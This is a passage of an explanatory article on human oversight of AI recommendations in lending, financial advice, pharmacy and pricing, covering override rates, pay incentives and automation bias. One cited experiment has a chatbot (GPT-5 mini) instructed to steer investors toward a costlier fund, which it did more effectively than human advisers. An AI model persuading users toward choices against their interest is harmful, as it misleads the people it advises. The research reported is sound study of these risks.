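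Customers would probably also follow bad advice more often when a banker delivered it, since they had no way of knowing which recommendations were wrong and the banker's appeal doesn't seem to depend on a judgment of quality. If the same percentages held for bad advice, 68 of every 100 customers would follow a wrong recommendation from an AI, and 79 would follow one from a banker with AI. The banker would need to catch about 14% of the errors to keep the number of customers acting on one from rising. In this small set of loans, the bankers removed one error and added another. Customers would also follow more of the good advice, so they could still be better off overall.

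Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by a banker with AI earned about 45% more than those advised by the AI alone, but whether they were better off in this experiment depends on the measure. The 45% figure is based on logarithms, which give a lot of weight to avoiding a total loss. Going from €0 to €100 counts more than five times as much as going from €100 to €231.

The average payoff across all three groups fell from €115 per decision before the advice to €111 after it. By the study's payoff formula, a customer who followed the bankers on every loan would have averaged €111, and one who followed the AI would have averaged €107, both less than customers' own first choices earned. Ten loans are far too few to judge an adviser by, but the results don't show that customers gained from getting advice. The reported gain is only relative to hearing from the AI alone.

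### Paying advisers to recommend the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested bad advice with human advisers who earned a commission. In the online experiment, participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index but charged different fees. For any given amount, one fund would leave the investor with more money whatever the market did, but working out which one took some arithmetic.

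Some investors first chatted with another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. The researchers picked that fund at random, so it could be the better or the worse one. Other investors chatted with an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to promote one of the funds. In a smaller additional group, the paid advisers were people who said they worked as financial advisers. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

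| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participant | 80% | 49% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82% | 38% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Chatbot presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |

Without any advice, 64% chose the better fund. Commissioned advisers therefore helped investors when their interests coincided and harmed them otherwise. Investors knew that their choice would determine whether a human adviser, or the participant who played the bank, received a bonus, but not which fund would trigger it. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's, with this disclosure, did not significantly change how strongly it influenced people.

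Doing well without advice didn't protect participants much either. Among those who had put larger amounts into the fund, 88% chose correctly on their own. That fell to about 70% when a paid participant promoted the worse fund and to 48% when the bank's chatbot promoted it.

Here people followed the machine more than the human, unlike in the German experiment, but both results could be true. Yang and colleagues mainly varied the label on the advice, while Greubel and colleagues let each adviser argue in their own words, and the chatbot seems to have argued better. A salesperson who reads out arguments written by an AI might combine the machine's persuasiveness with the trust people place in a human, but neither experiment tested that.

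People may also follow whichever recommendation they receive. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then randomly showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolio. Nearly all of them moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. The study shows how easily advice can move people, but it doesn't show whether the advice harms them, because no real pension was at stake and neither recommendation was clearly wrong.

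### Advisers who earn more from costlier funds

Field evidence on conflicted advice predates this software. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors, posing as clients with different investments, to financial advisers. The advisers were in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some auditors presented portfolios that chased recent high returns, a mistake that served the advisers' financial interests. Others held a lot of their employer's stock or had very cheap index funds, neither of which served those interests.

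The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced mistakes that served the advisers' own interests. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio. Schoar said the team was initially concerned that many advisers live on the fees their customers generate, and that honest advisers might struggle to compete with those who make exaggerated claims.

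A client would have trouble noticing the cost. If $100,000 grows by 6% a year, it becomes about $321,000 after 20 years. In a fund that charges an extra percentage point a year, it becomes about $265,000, which is still more than double the original investment.

The audit shows what advisers recommended but doesn't isolate the effect of how they were paid, because it didn't compare them with similar salaried advisers. Some may have believed what they said. Greubel and colleagues cite research suggesting that advisers may put their own money into the same costly products they recommend.

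### Scorecards and software in the bank branch

Bank staff can feel sales pressure even without large commissions. In late 2024 two Canadian regulators, the Ontario Securities Commission and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization, surveyed 2,863 people who sell mutual funds in the Ontario branches of five large banks. According to their report, *Sales Culture Concerns at Five of Canada's Bank-Affiliated Dealers*, bonuses and other variable pay made up only about 10% of the average seller's income. Yet 68% felt sales pressure at least sometimes, and 44% agreed that staff feared losing their jobs if they missed targets.

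Much of this pressure came from scorecards, which regularly compare employees' results with their targets and often with their colleagues' results. More than half said the scorecards added significant pressure to sell. One in four said clients had at least sometimes received recommendations that weren't in their interests, and 5% said this happened often or always. Sellers who felt more pressure were more likely to report such recommendations.

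These answers describe what staff had noticed around them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of recommendations were bad. Unhappy employees may also report both more pressure and more bad advice. Lack of knowledge was a problem too, since 23% of these fund sellers couldn't identify the definition of the management expense ratio, the main measure of what a fund costs.

The regulators have since followed up with compliance exams at the five dealers, according to Investment Executive. In October 2026, Canada's securities regulators also banned chargebacks, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Canadian securities regulators publish final amendments prohibiting chargebacks in investment fund distribution* (2026). Under a chargeback, an adviser who receives a commission up front has to repay some or all of it if the client sells the fund too soon. That gives the adviser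 a reason to talk the client out of selling, even when selling would be sensible.

Banks can also buy software that suggests which product to offer next, either directly to the customer or through an employee. *Maximizing customer value through AI driven relationships*, from the vendor Pega, describes two kinds of model behind such suggestions. One estimates how relevant an offer is to the customer, and the other calculates what it is worth to the bank.

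Suppose a bank ranked its offers by multiplying the chance of a sale by the profit. A savings account with a 10% chance of acceptance and a profit of €50 would score 5. A managed fund with a 4% chance and a profit of €200 would score 8 and appear first, though the customer is less likely to want it. An employee who saw only the top suggestion might assume it was the best match for the customer and recommend it in person.

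Pega's description is sales material. No independent field study appears to have measured how often bank employees pass on such suggestions or how many of the products suit the customers who buy them.

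## Loan officers with targets and the power to override

At a lending company in China's Zhejiang province, an AI recommends whether to approve each small-business loan, but a loan officer makes the final decision, an authority that the German bank took away from its loan consultants. The officers also have a sales incentive, because the company counts how many loans each of them approves. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended denying 61% of those loans.

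Officers alone decided on the company's loans until 2020, and the AI alone decided from 2021 to mid-2023. Then regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24%, which limited how much extra the AI could charge risky borrowers. Growing competition also pushed the company to look for a wider range of customers. It hired experienced officers from other lenders to add their judgment to the AI's. So some of the loans they approved against the AI's advice were probably ones the company hoped they would find.

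An employee called a customer officer helps each applicant fill in the forms. The AI then analyzes over 20,000 variables and recommends approval or denial. It also suggests an amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends denial. The company randomly assigns the case to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, makes a decision and writes down the reasons.

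### Why 61% is not an override rate

The 61% isn't an override rate, because it is a share of approved loans rather than of all recommendations. Privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applications, so the researchers couldn't count the denials that officers upheld. If officers approved 1,000 loans, 609 of them against the AI's advice, and upheld 400 denials, they overrode 60% of the AI's denials. If they upheld 4,000, they overrode only 13%.

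Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't affect their results, because the officer agreed with the AI on them and so added nothing. That is reasonable for a study of what officers add. But the missing applications include all those that the AI wrongly denied and an officer then denied too. Officers passed on those errors, and without a count of them, nobody can calculate what share of the AI's wrong denials officers caught.

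The 61% also leaves out smaller overrides. Officers usually offered borrowers more generous terms than the AI recommended. On average, they approved a credit line of about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, at an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and for 25 months instead of 17. Competition from other lenders may partly explain the lower rate. Overrides in the other direction seem to have been uncommon, since the company told the researchers that officers rarely reject a loan the AI would approve.

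### Did the officers do better than the AI?

The researchers estimate that officers' changes added profit equal to 0.2% of the amount lent on average, though they reduced profit on 43% of the loans. To estimate what the company would have earned by following the AI, the researchers assume that it would have lent the money from loans the AI would have denied to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. That rate was lower on average than the rates the AI had suggested for those loans, so the assumption lowers the estimated profit from following the AI and raises the estimated benefit of the officers' changes.

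The result of one of the paper's worked examples depends on another assumption. The AI recommended a credit line of up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer approved up to 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. The paper calculates that the officer's terms earned 2,442 yuan more profit than the AI's would have. This assumes that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the AI's limit, because that limit was half the officer's. But the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000, and if the borrower had drawn that much at the AI's higher rate, the AI's terms would have earned about 1,050 yuan more than the officer's.

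Chen and colleagues made their choice because borrowers with higher limits tend to borrow more. But an average gain of 0.2% doesn't show whether the officers did better than the AI, because different assumptions could turn such a small gain into a loss.

Profit is also a poor guide to whether borrowers benefited. About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defines as having a payment more than ten days late. The company nearly always recovers the principal, but its methods can include shaming a borrower into paying by contacting relatives and business associates. So an officer could override a correct denial, leave a shopkeeper with a debt he can't manage, and still appear to have added value.

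### Falling behind on the office screen

The company installed a screen in its meeting room that shows officers' progress in real time, so they can compare themselves with their colleagues. The researchers counted an officer as under peer pressure if he had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had in the same period a week earlier. This applied to 41% of the loans, and on those loans officers' contribution to profit was lower by 0.7% of the amount lent, or 700 yuan for every 100,000.

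This result holds up better than the average does. When the researchers changed the AI's assumed interest rate, left out loans that had defaulted, or assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, the estimated loss ranged from about 0.4% to 0.75%. Officers who were behind couldn't pick easier cases, because the company assigned applications at random. But an officer may be behind because he slept badly, which could hurt his decisions even without a screen on the wall. The study measures profit, so it doesn't show whether officers who were behind approved more of the loans the AI had denied or just agreed to worse terms.

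On July 1, 2024, the company changed how it evaluated officers. Until then, it had no formal policy that took loan quality into account. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. The table shows how much more or less profit officers contributed under various conditions before and after the change, as a percentage of the amount lent.

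| Condition | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer was behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Favoritism toward borrowers from home appears to have declined, along with losses on applications from remote areas, where loan officers can't easily visit customer officers to check their work. In the second half of the year, both effects were small enough to be due to chance. Officers also seem to have made better use of what they learned about borrowers' families. This suggests that they took more care once defaults counted against them.

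However, falling behind on approvals did more harm after the change. Half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals, so an officer who spent longer on each case could more easily fall behind and have to rush. Losses at peak hours appeared only after the change, and Chen and colleagues attribute them to the greater mental effort of worrying about quality. There was no control group, and at around the same time the company separated its loan department from the department that finds applicants. The same executive had previously run both, so the separation itself might have made officers less lenient.

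The researchers also blame algorithm aversion for some of the officers' poor decisions. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model." Officers contributed less profit when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed, and much less when the borrower had loans from other lenders, a complicated case that the AI should handle better. These measures are indirect, since an officer who asks for a bank statement may just be careful. The researchers also suggest that some officers changed the AI's recommendations to show that the company still needed them. The German consultants hid their software for a similar reason.

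### Changing the data until the computer agrees

An officer who can't override a computer may still be able to change the information it uses. A few of the German consultants did this by altering the record of how long a customer had lived in the country. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) documented something similar on a much larger scale at a major European bank, using 242,011 consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010.

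The bank's scoring model rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected any rated worse than a cutoff. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could edit the customer's details and request a new rating. They requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application.

Loan officers had good reason to keep trying. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving an already acceptable rating by one notch, so getting a customer past the cutoff mattered most. The bank also ranked the officers at least once a week.

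In May 2009 an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, which missed the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then seemed to have second thoughts, rejected the application and changed the debts to €19,000. The rating missed the cutoff again, so the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

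Some repeat ratings were legitimate, because officers also had to correct typing errors. But repeat ratings jumped at the cutoff, and when the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it. The bank had left officers' targets unchanged, so they had to find the same amount of business among fewer eligible customers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of ratings also went with a default rate 10% to 15% higher, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between loans, customers and officers. If officers had mostly been correcting mistakes, the extra ratings should not have predicted more defaults.

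The bank's official systems kept only the last rating and deleted the rest. They would have shown the €4,000 loan going to a customer with €10,000 of debt whom the model had rated acceptable, so the officer's approval would have appeared to follow the model's advice. An auditor calculating an override rate for the whole bank would have found zero. The researchers could see the earlier attempts only because one risk management system archived them. Officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's own risk managers rarely used the archive.

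This is roughly the reverse of error laundering, because an officer's false figure reaches the customer as the computer's judgment. A borrower who hears that the system has approved him may take this as evidence that he can afford the loan. The false figures could also mislead the bank if it used the final records to train its next model. The records would show customers with apparently modest debts defaulting, so the model might learn to treat low debt as a weaker sign that a customer will repay. That would be unfair to customers whose officers had entered accurate figures.

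The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), adds that officers with low sales manipulated more toward the end of the year. It estimates that paying officers bonuses for loans reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Wanting the prediction but not the explanation

Paying officers based on whether borrowers repay would remove the reason to falsify debts, but it could give them a different reason to leave an AI's errors uncorrected. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private US lender and use an AI's predictions to help decide on real $10,000 loans. Some could also find out how the AI had reached its predictions.

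Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by the AI and the other high-risk. They could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both, according to Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). The plan called for 2,500 online participants for this experiment. Half were to receive a fixed payment, and the other half a payment tied to repayment. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, lists the fixed bonus as $0.50 and the bonus for a repaid loan as $1.00.

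*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation for it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, a relative increase of 19.5%. That difference was largest when the explanation was presented as a check on whether the AI had used sensitive characteristics such as race and gender.

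Those who did learn that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the two borrowers equally. The explanation could therefore make the more profitable option uncomfortable for someone on the repayment bonus. If they didn't look at it, they could follow the AI without knowing that it might be discriminating.

The difference between the two groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. It also faded when he described the explanation as purely financial. This suggests that people trying to earn a bonus weren't just unwilling to spend time on details. Differences in how accurate participants expected the AI to be didn't account for the result either.

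Other people disapproved of this kind of ignorance. Participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the AI.

Professional loan officers might behave differently, since they have training, legal duties and far more than a dollar at stake. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence here that pay can affect what a worker chooses to know. It also suggests a limit on how much an on-screen explanation can help. The German consultants had a list of reasons and hid it from customers, but a loan officer who never opens the explanation can truthfully say he didn't know the AI had used a customer's race.

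A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when there is nothing uncomfortable in them. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labeled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. Then they learned that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was behind the label, the label was probably wrong. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for it than before. Their offers rose only when they were walked through the reasoning, in which case they rose by 23.7%.

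A real loan officer could easily make the same mistake. She might learn in an interview that a gap in an applicant's employment was harmless, feel that she now understands the case, and not check whether the gap was the reason for the AI's unfavorable assessment. Her pay doesn't cause this error, so changing how she is paid wouldn't help.

### When an officer's judgment helps

The Chinese officers were most useful when they learned something in the interview that the AI couldn't easily know. They added more profit when their notes mentioned a family's willingness to help with repayments, or explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash that might otherwise count against the borrower. For example, one borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The gains were modest, at 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent, somewhat less than officers lost by being behind their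 colleagues.

*Machine + Man*, a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), tested discretion more directly. It involved 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit and used an outside firm's AI to decide how much credit to give each customer. Half of them, chosen at random, got a slider that let them move the AI's recommended credit limit up or down. Their departures from the recommendations then grew by 18% more than those of the other companies.

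Customers of the companies with the slider later paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But the extra discretion measurably reduced risk only for private businesses with no public financial statements or social media accounts. Current AI can probably find and interpret more information about obscure businesses than the 2019 system could.

Discretion made credit risk worse when several suppliers were competing for the customer. The companies with the slider also won more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted the risk. Suppliers earn money by selling goods, and they extend credit partly to make the sale. The AI predicted only whether customers would pay late, so it would be wrong to call every override a mistake. Costello and colleagues couldn't observe what the individual lenders stood to gain, so they couldn't separate good business judgment from a salesperson's eagerness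 to close a deal.

Officers can also help by noticing when the AI's reasoning doesn't hold together. *The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information was available and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those either made alone.

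In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, co-author Tian Lu explained that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made the results worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed contradictory, such as if it called an applicant risky while listing mostly favorable facts. Seeing the rationale didn't make them disagree much more often, but they chose better when to do so. This led to fewer wrongful rejections without a significant increase in bad loans.

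Override rates would not have shown that improvement, because they would have been similar with and without the rationale. The benefit also depends on evaluators reading the rationale, which many of Chan's participants chose not to do. The experiment varied what evaluators could see but not how they were paid, so it is unclear whether officers with a daily approval target would be as selective.

Human judgment compares less favorably with automation in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared human underwriters with full automation at a car lender, using 140,000 randomly assigned applications. The loans the machine handled earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones.

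This study compared underwriters with a machine, so it doesn't show what the underwriters would have done with the machine's advice. But limited ability doesn't seem to be the only reason they did worse. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, the gap was larger at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues describe that conflict as an incentive to underprice loans to win the customer's business.

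### Which way pay pushes an officer

None of these field studies randomly changed officers' pay while they were working with an AI. The closest evidence on pay alone comes from *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), which studied a company that moved its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. It found that the officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and default rates rose by 28%. Officers paid this way who also had an AI's recommendations would presumably override many of its denials and few of its approvals. The Chinese lender's officers did lean strongly that way, though the company's wish for new customers could explain some of it.

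A bonus for repayment has the opposite effect. Suppose an officer gains 1 point for each loan that a customer repays and loses 10 for each default. She gains from approving a loan, on average, only if the chance of repayment is above 91%. If the AI denies an applicant whose real chance is 85%, she will uphold the denial, even if the lender could profit from the loan at a fair interest rate. Even if both learned the same things in the interview, a colleague who earns a point for every approval will make the loan, and would make it just as readily if the chance were 50%.

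Pay can therefore change how often officers override the AI without making them any better at recognizing its mistakes. The officer with the repayment bonus will look cautious, and the one paid by volume will look independent, but neither has a reason to investigate why the AI denied the applicant. If the reason was the applicant's race, the first officer would rather not know, and the second would approve the loan without finding out.

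## What the cases show about override rates, pay and deference

The table compares the eight cases. The published rates measure different things.

| Case | Who could override the machine | What the worker gained or lost by it | Published rate | Direction of overrides | Did the customer know of the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection cameras at car dealerships | The service adviser | Usually lost commission by deleting a repair | None published | Unknown | Depended on the dealer |
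| Damage scanners at Hertz | Nobody at the branch; a reviewer if the customer objected | Nothing known | None published | Unknown | Yes |
| Safety warnings in pharmacies | The pharmacist | Saved time and kept the sale | Up to 71.9% of warnings overridden | Toward selling the drug | Usually not |
| Prompts that a manufacturer paid for | The doctor | Nothing | None published | Unknown | Apparently not |
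| Call-center suggestions | Support agents, but not Assurance's sales agents | Support agents lost time by checking; sales agents could lose commission or their job | Support agents followed 38% of suggestions in one study and used one in 21.5% of chats in another | Not measured | Not at Alibaba, where only agents saw the suggestions |
| Refused loans at a large German bank | Officially nobody; a few consultants altered the data | Pay unknown | None published | Toward approval | Not if the consultant masked the decision |
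| Investment advice at a German savings bank | The banker | €10 for a correct recommendation, on two of the ten loans | Bankers agreed with the AI in 70% of cases | Not reported | Two of the three groups of customers did |
| Small-business loans in Zhejiang | The loan officer | Credit for each approval | No override rate; the AI had advised against 61% of approved loans | Mostly toward approval | Not reported |

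### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table's percentages are shares of different things, so they don't show that pharmacists ignore their software far more than bankers do. The pharmacists' 71.9% is a share of warnings, Alibaba's 21.5% is a share of chats, and the Chinese lender's 61% is a share of approved loans. If a support agent received five suggestions in a chat and sent one, the agent would be counted as having used the AI in that chat, despite ignoring 80% of its suggestions.

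The right override rate also differs from case to case. With perfect judgment, a pharmacist would override most warnings, while a banker at the savings bank would have disagreed with the AI about three of the ten loans. The real bankers also disagreed 30% of the time, but the advice they most often gave corrected only one of the AI's three mistakes.

Hotel managers can appear to follow pricing software closely or to ignore it for weeks, depending on whether one counts only their price changes or also the time between them. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) analyzes almost 6 million daily price observations from nine hotels over about 14 months. The software changed its recommended price for a given room and date about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation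 exactly about 67% of the time on average, and about 85% of the time if the previous price had matched the previous recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues blame the effort of changing prices, since accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in. They also infer from their model that the software exaggerated price changes by about 20%, because a manager was more likely to act on a large change than a small one. If so, managers who copied its prices passed a deliberate distortion on to their guests. The researchers estimate that letting the software set prices by itself would still have reduced losses from bad pricing by 4% to 36%, compared with 1% to 2% under the managers' existing practice.

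### Which studies allow a catch rate

Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if they know which recommendations were wrong, and in most studies they don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) screened 729 search results and found only 22 papers that objectively measured whether people accepted an AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the papers provide little evidence about how people respond to AI advice in their own jobs.

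*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions on questions with known answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people had initially disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. That figure leaves out cases in which the person had made the same mistake as the AI. On average, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. People initially disagreed with it in 13 of those and kept the right answer in about 10, so they caught roughly 45% of the AI's errors.

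People also often rejected good advice. In another 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and people initially disagreed, but they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. By these averages, people overrode the AI in about 24 of every 100 cases and were wrong to do so in about 14 of those 24.

Among the eight cases, only the savings bank's experiment gives a direct catch rate, one in three, and three errors are far too few to rely on. Data from the primary care practices that had screened out unimportant drug warnings give a rough range. Clinicians there overrode 60% of warnings, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians correctly dismissed about 41 of every 100 warnings. Nobody checked the 40 they accepted, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 51%, if none of the 40 were worth heeding, to 100%, if all were.

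Alibaba's data allow only an approximate catch rate, which counts a suggestion as wrong if the AI's diagnosis differed from the agent's. By that measure, the lowest-rated agents caught 63% of wrong suggestions, but mostly because they ignored the assistant in general. The Chicago Tribune's pharmacy test doesn't provide a catch rate because the reporters didn't know whether the software had displayed a warning. The published data on the dealerships, Hertz and the Chinese lender don't support any estimate.

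### Do workers accept whatever brings a sale?

Workers may accept recommendations that bring a sale and dismiss those that prevent one. This hypothesis fits every row of the table in which the direction of overrides is known. Pharmacists sold the drug despite the warning, Chinese loan officers approved borrowers the AI would have denied, and the few German consultants who altered data did so to get a loan approved.

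The best evidence comes from the European bank whose officers edited customers' details until the computer accepted them. The lender that began paying its officers by volume also shows that pay can push decisions toward a sale, though no AI advised those officers.

However, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most of these examples workers could override the AI only in favor of a sale. A pharmacist can override a warning only by dispensing the drug, and a loan officer can override a denial only by approving the loan. A proper test would also measure how often the same workers reject a recommendation to sell. Dealership cameras produce many such recommendations, but nobody has published how often advisers delete them. The Chinese lender's AI recommended both approvals and denials, and the company told researchers that officers rarely rejected a loan the AI would approve. That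 supports the hypothesis, although the company had hired those officers partly to find good borrowers whom the AI would have turned away.

Some evidence points the other way. Hospital doctors override interaction warnings at least as often as pharmacists do, though the doctors generally don't gain from a sale. The hotel managers are a counterexample that is harder to explain. Most of the hotels were small and family-run, so better prices would probably have benefited them directly, yet they left potentially profitable recommendations unused for weeks.

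Other causes can produce the same rates. Alert fatigue would lead pharmacists to dismiss warnings even if they earned nothing from the sale. Workers may also be right to accept most of a model's decisions when it is better than they are. At the car lender where a machine outperformed human underwriters, an underwriter who accepted all of its decisions would probably have improved the results. Workers with no authority to override the model pass on every decision, whether or not it brings a sale.

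People may also favor advice that suits them for reasons other than pay. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment on whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more likely to act on a low algorithmic score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a Dutch teacher. The experimenters called this selective adherence and distinguished it from automation bias. A sales incentive could have a similar effect by making some advice more welcome.

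The hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for loan officers paid by volume. Pharmacists' behavior can be explained without it, and it hasn't been tested for service advisers, where it matters most. In another study that Romeo and Conti review, people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed something than noticing a false alarm. If the same is true at dealerships, advisers without a commission should correct a larger share of the camera's wrong "replace" verdicts than of its wrong "fine" verdicts. If advisers on commission did the opposite, pay would be a likely cause.

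### Why people check less when nothing is for sale

Workers can also stop checking when they have nothing to gain from an error. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment from before the current generation of AI in which 181 professional recruiters were each asked to review 44 job applications and pick candidates by math ability. The applications were based on real people's test scores, so the correct answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

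Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and they made better judgments on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account. They also did better when Dell'Acqua counted only whether each decision was right or wrong, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without one.

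Dell'Acqua's model explains the drop in effort without assuming that recruiters trust the AI too much. In a simplified version, checking always gives the right answer but takes effort, so a recruiter checks only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 20 points. With the AI that is right 75% of the time, checking adds 25 points, so the recruiter checks. With the AI that is right 85% of the time, it adds only 15 points, so the recruiter doesn't. The recruiter is therefore right every time with the worse AI and 85% of the time with the better one.

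*Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that workers can rationally check less than their employer would want, without any bias. It also finds that tiny differences in how reliably people can check may lead to very different behavior. What looks like deference may therefore be a reasonable decision about how to spend time. An adviser who accepts a scan without walking over to the car may trust the camera or may have decided that the walk isn't worth the time, and the shop's log would look the same in either case.

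But some trust in machines is misplaced. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker automation bias among experts doing their usual work. Reading mammograms is a radiologist's usual work, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience protects people better than anything else, but even the most experienced radiologists in this study were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

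*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, pooled five studies and reported an odds ratio of 4.89 for following incorrect AI advice, with a plausible range of about 2 to 11. It seems to include the same mammogram study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's result.

The evidence on whether responsibility makes people check more is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface as factors that seem to affect the size of automation bias. But in a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti cover, telling people that the AI could make errors led them to check more, while emphasizing their responsibility had no significant effect.

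*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, found that the label given to a document's author made no significant difference on average, though the name a company gives its software may still matter. The researchers gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that the author was an AI employee named ALEX-3, and others that it was a human employee named Alex. The analysis included 813 managers.

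The result was different for the roughly 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts. In this group, calling the AI an employee lowered a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share who asked for a further review rose from 50% to about 72%, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. These managers also assigned themselves nine percentage points less of the responsibility and the AI eight points more.

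If the proportion was similar among those who finished the experiment, only about 60 managers in each condition came from such companies, so the finding needs to be replicated. News coverage can omit that the effect was limited to these managers, as Rogelberg (2026) does in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But if the effect is real, a company could make its workers check less carefully without changing their pay or the software.

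### Which reason fits each case

Lack of authority best explains why staff at Hertz and the large German bank didn't override the system. We can be fairly confident of this because Hertz's branch staff and the bank's loan consultants couldn't change the decision, whatever they believed or earned.

The best explanation for why doctors accepted the opioid maker's pain alert is that they didn't know who had helped write it. Confidence in this explanation is also fairly high.

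Pay is the best explanation for the loan officers who had targets. This explanation is very likely at the European bank, where the manipulation followed the cutoff, but only moderately likely at the Chinese lender, which wanted some of those approvals. At dealerships, pay is a plausible guess based on how advisers are paid and how mechanics responded to higher commissions, but confidence should be low because there are no data on overrides.

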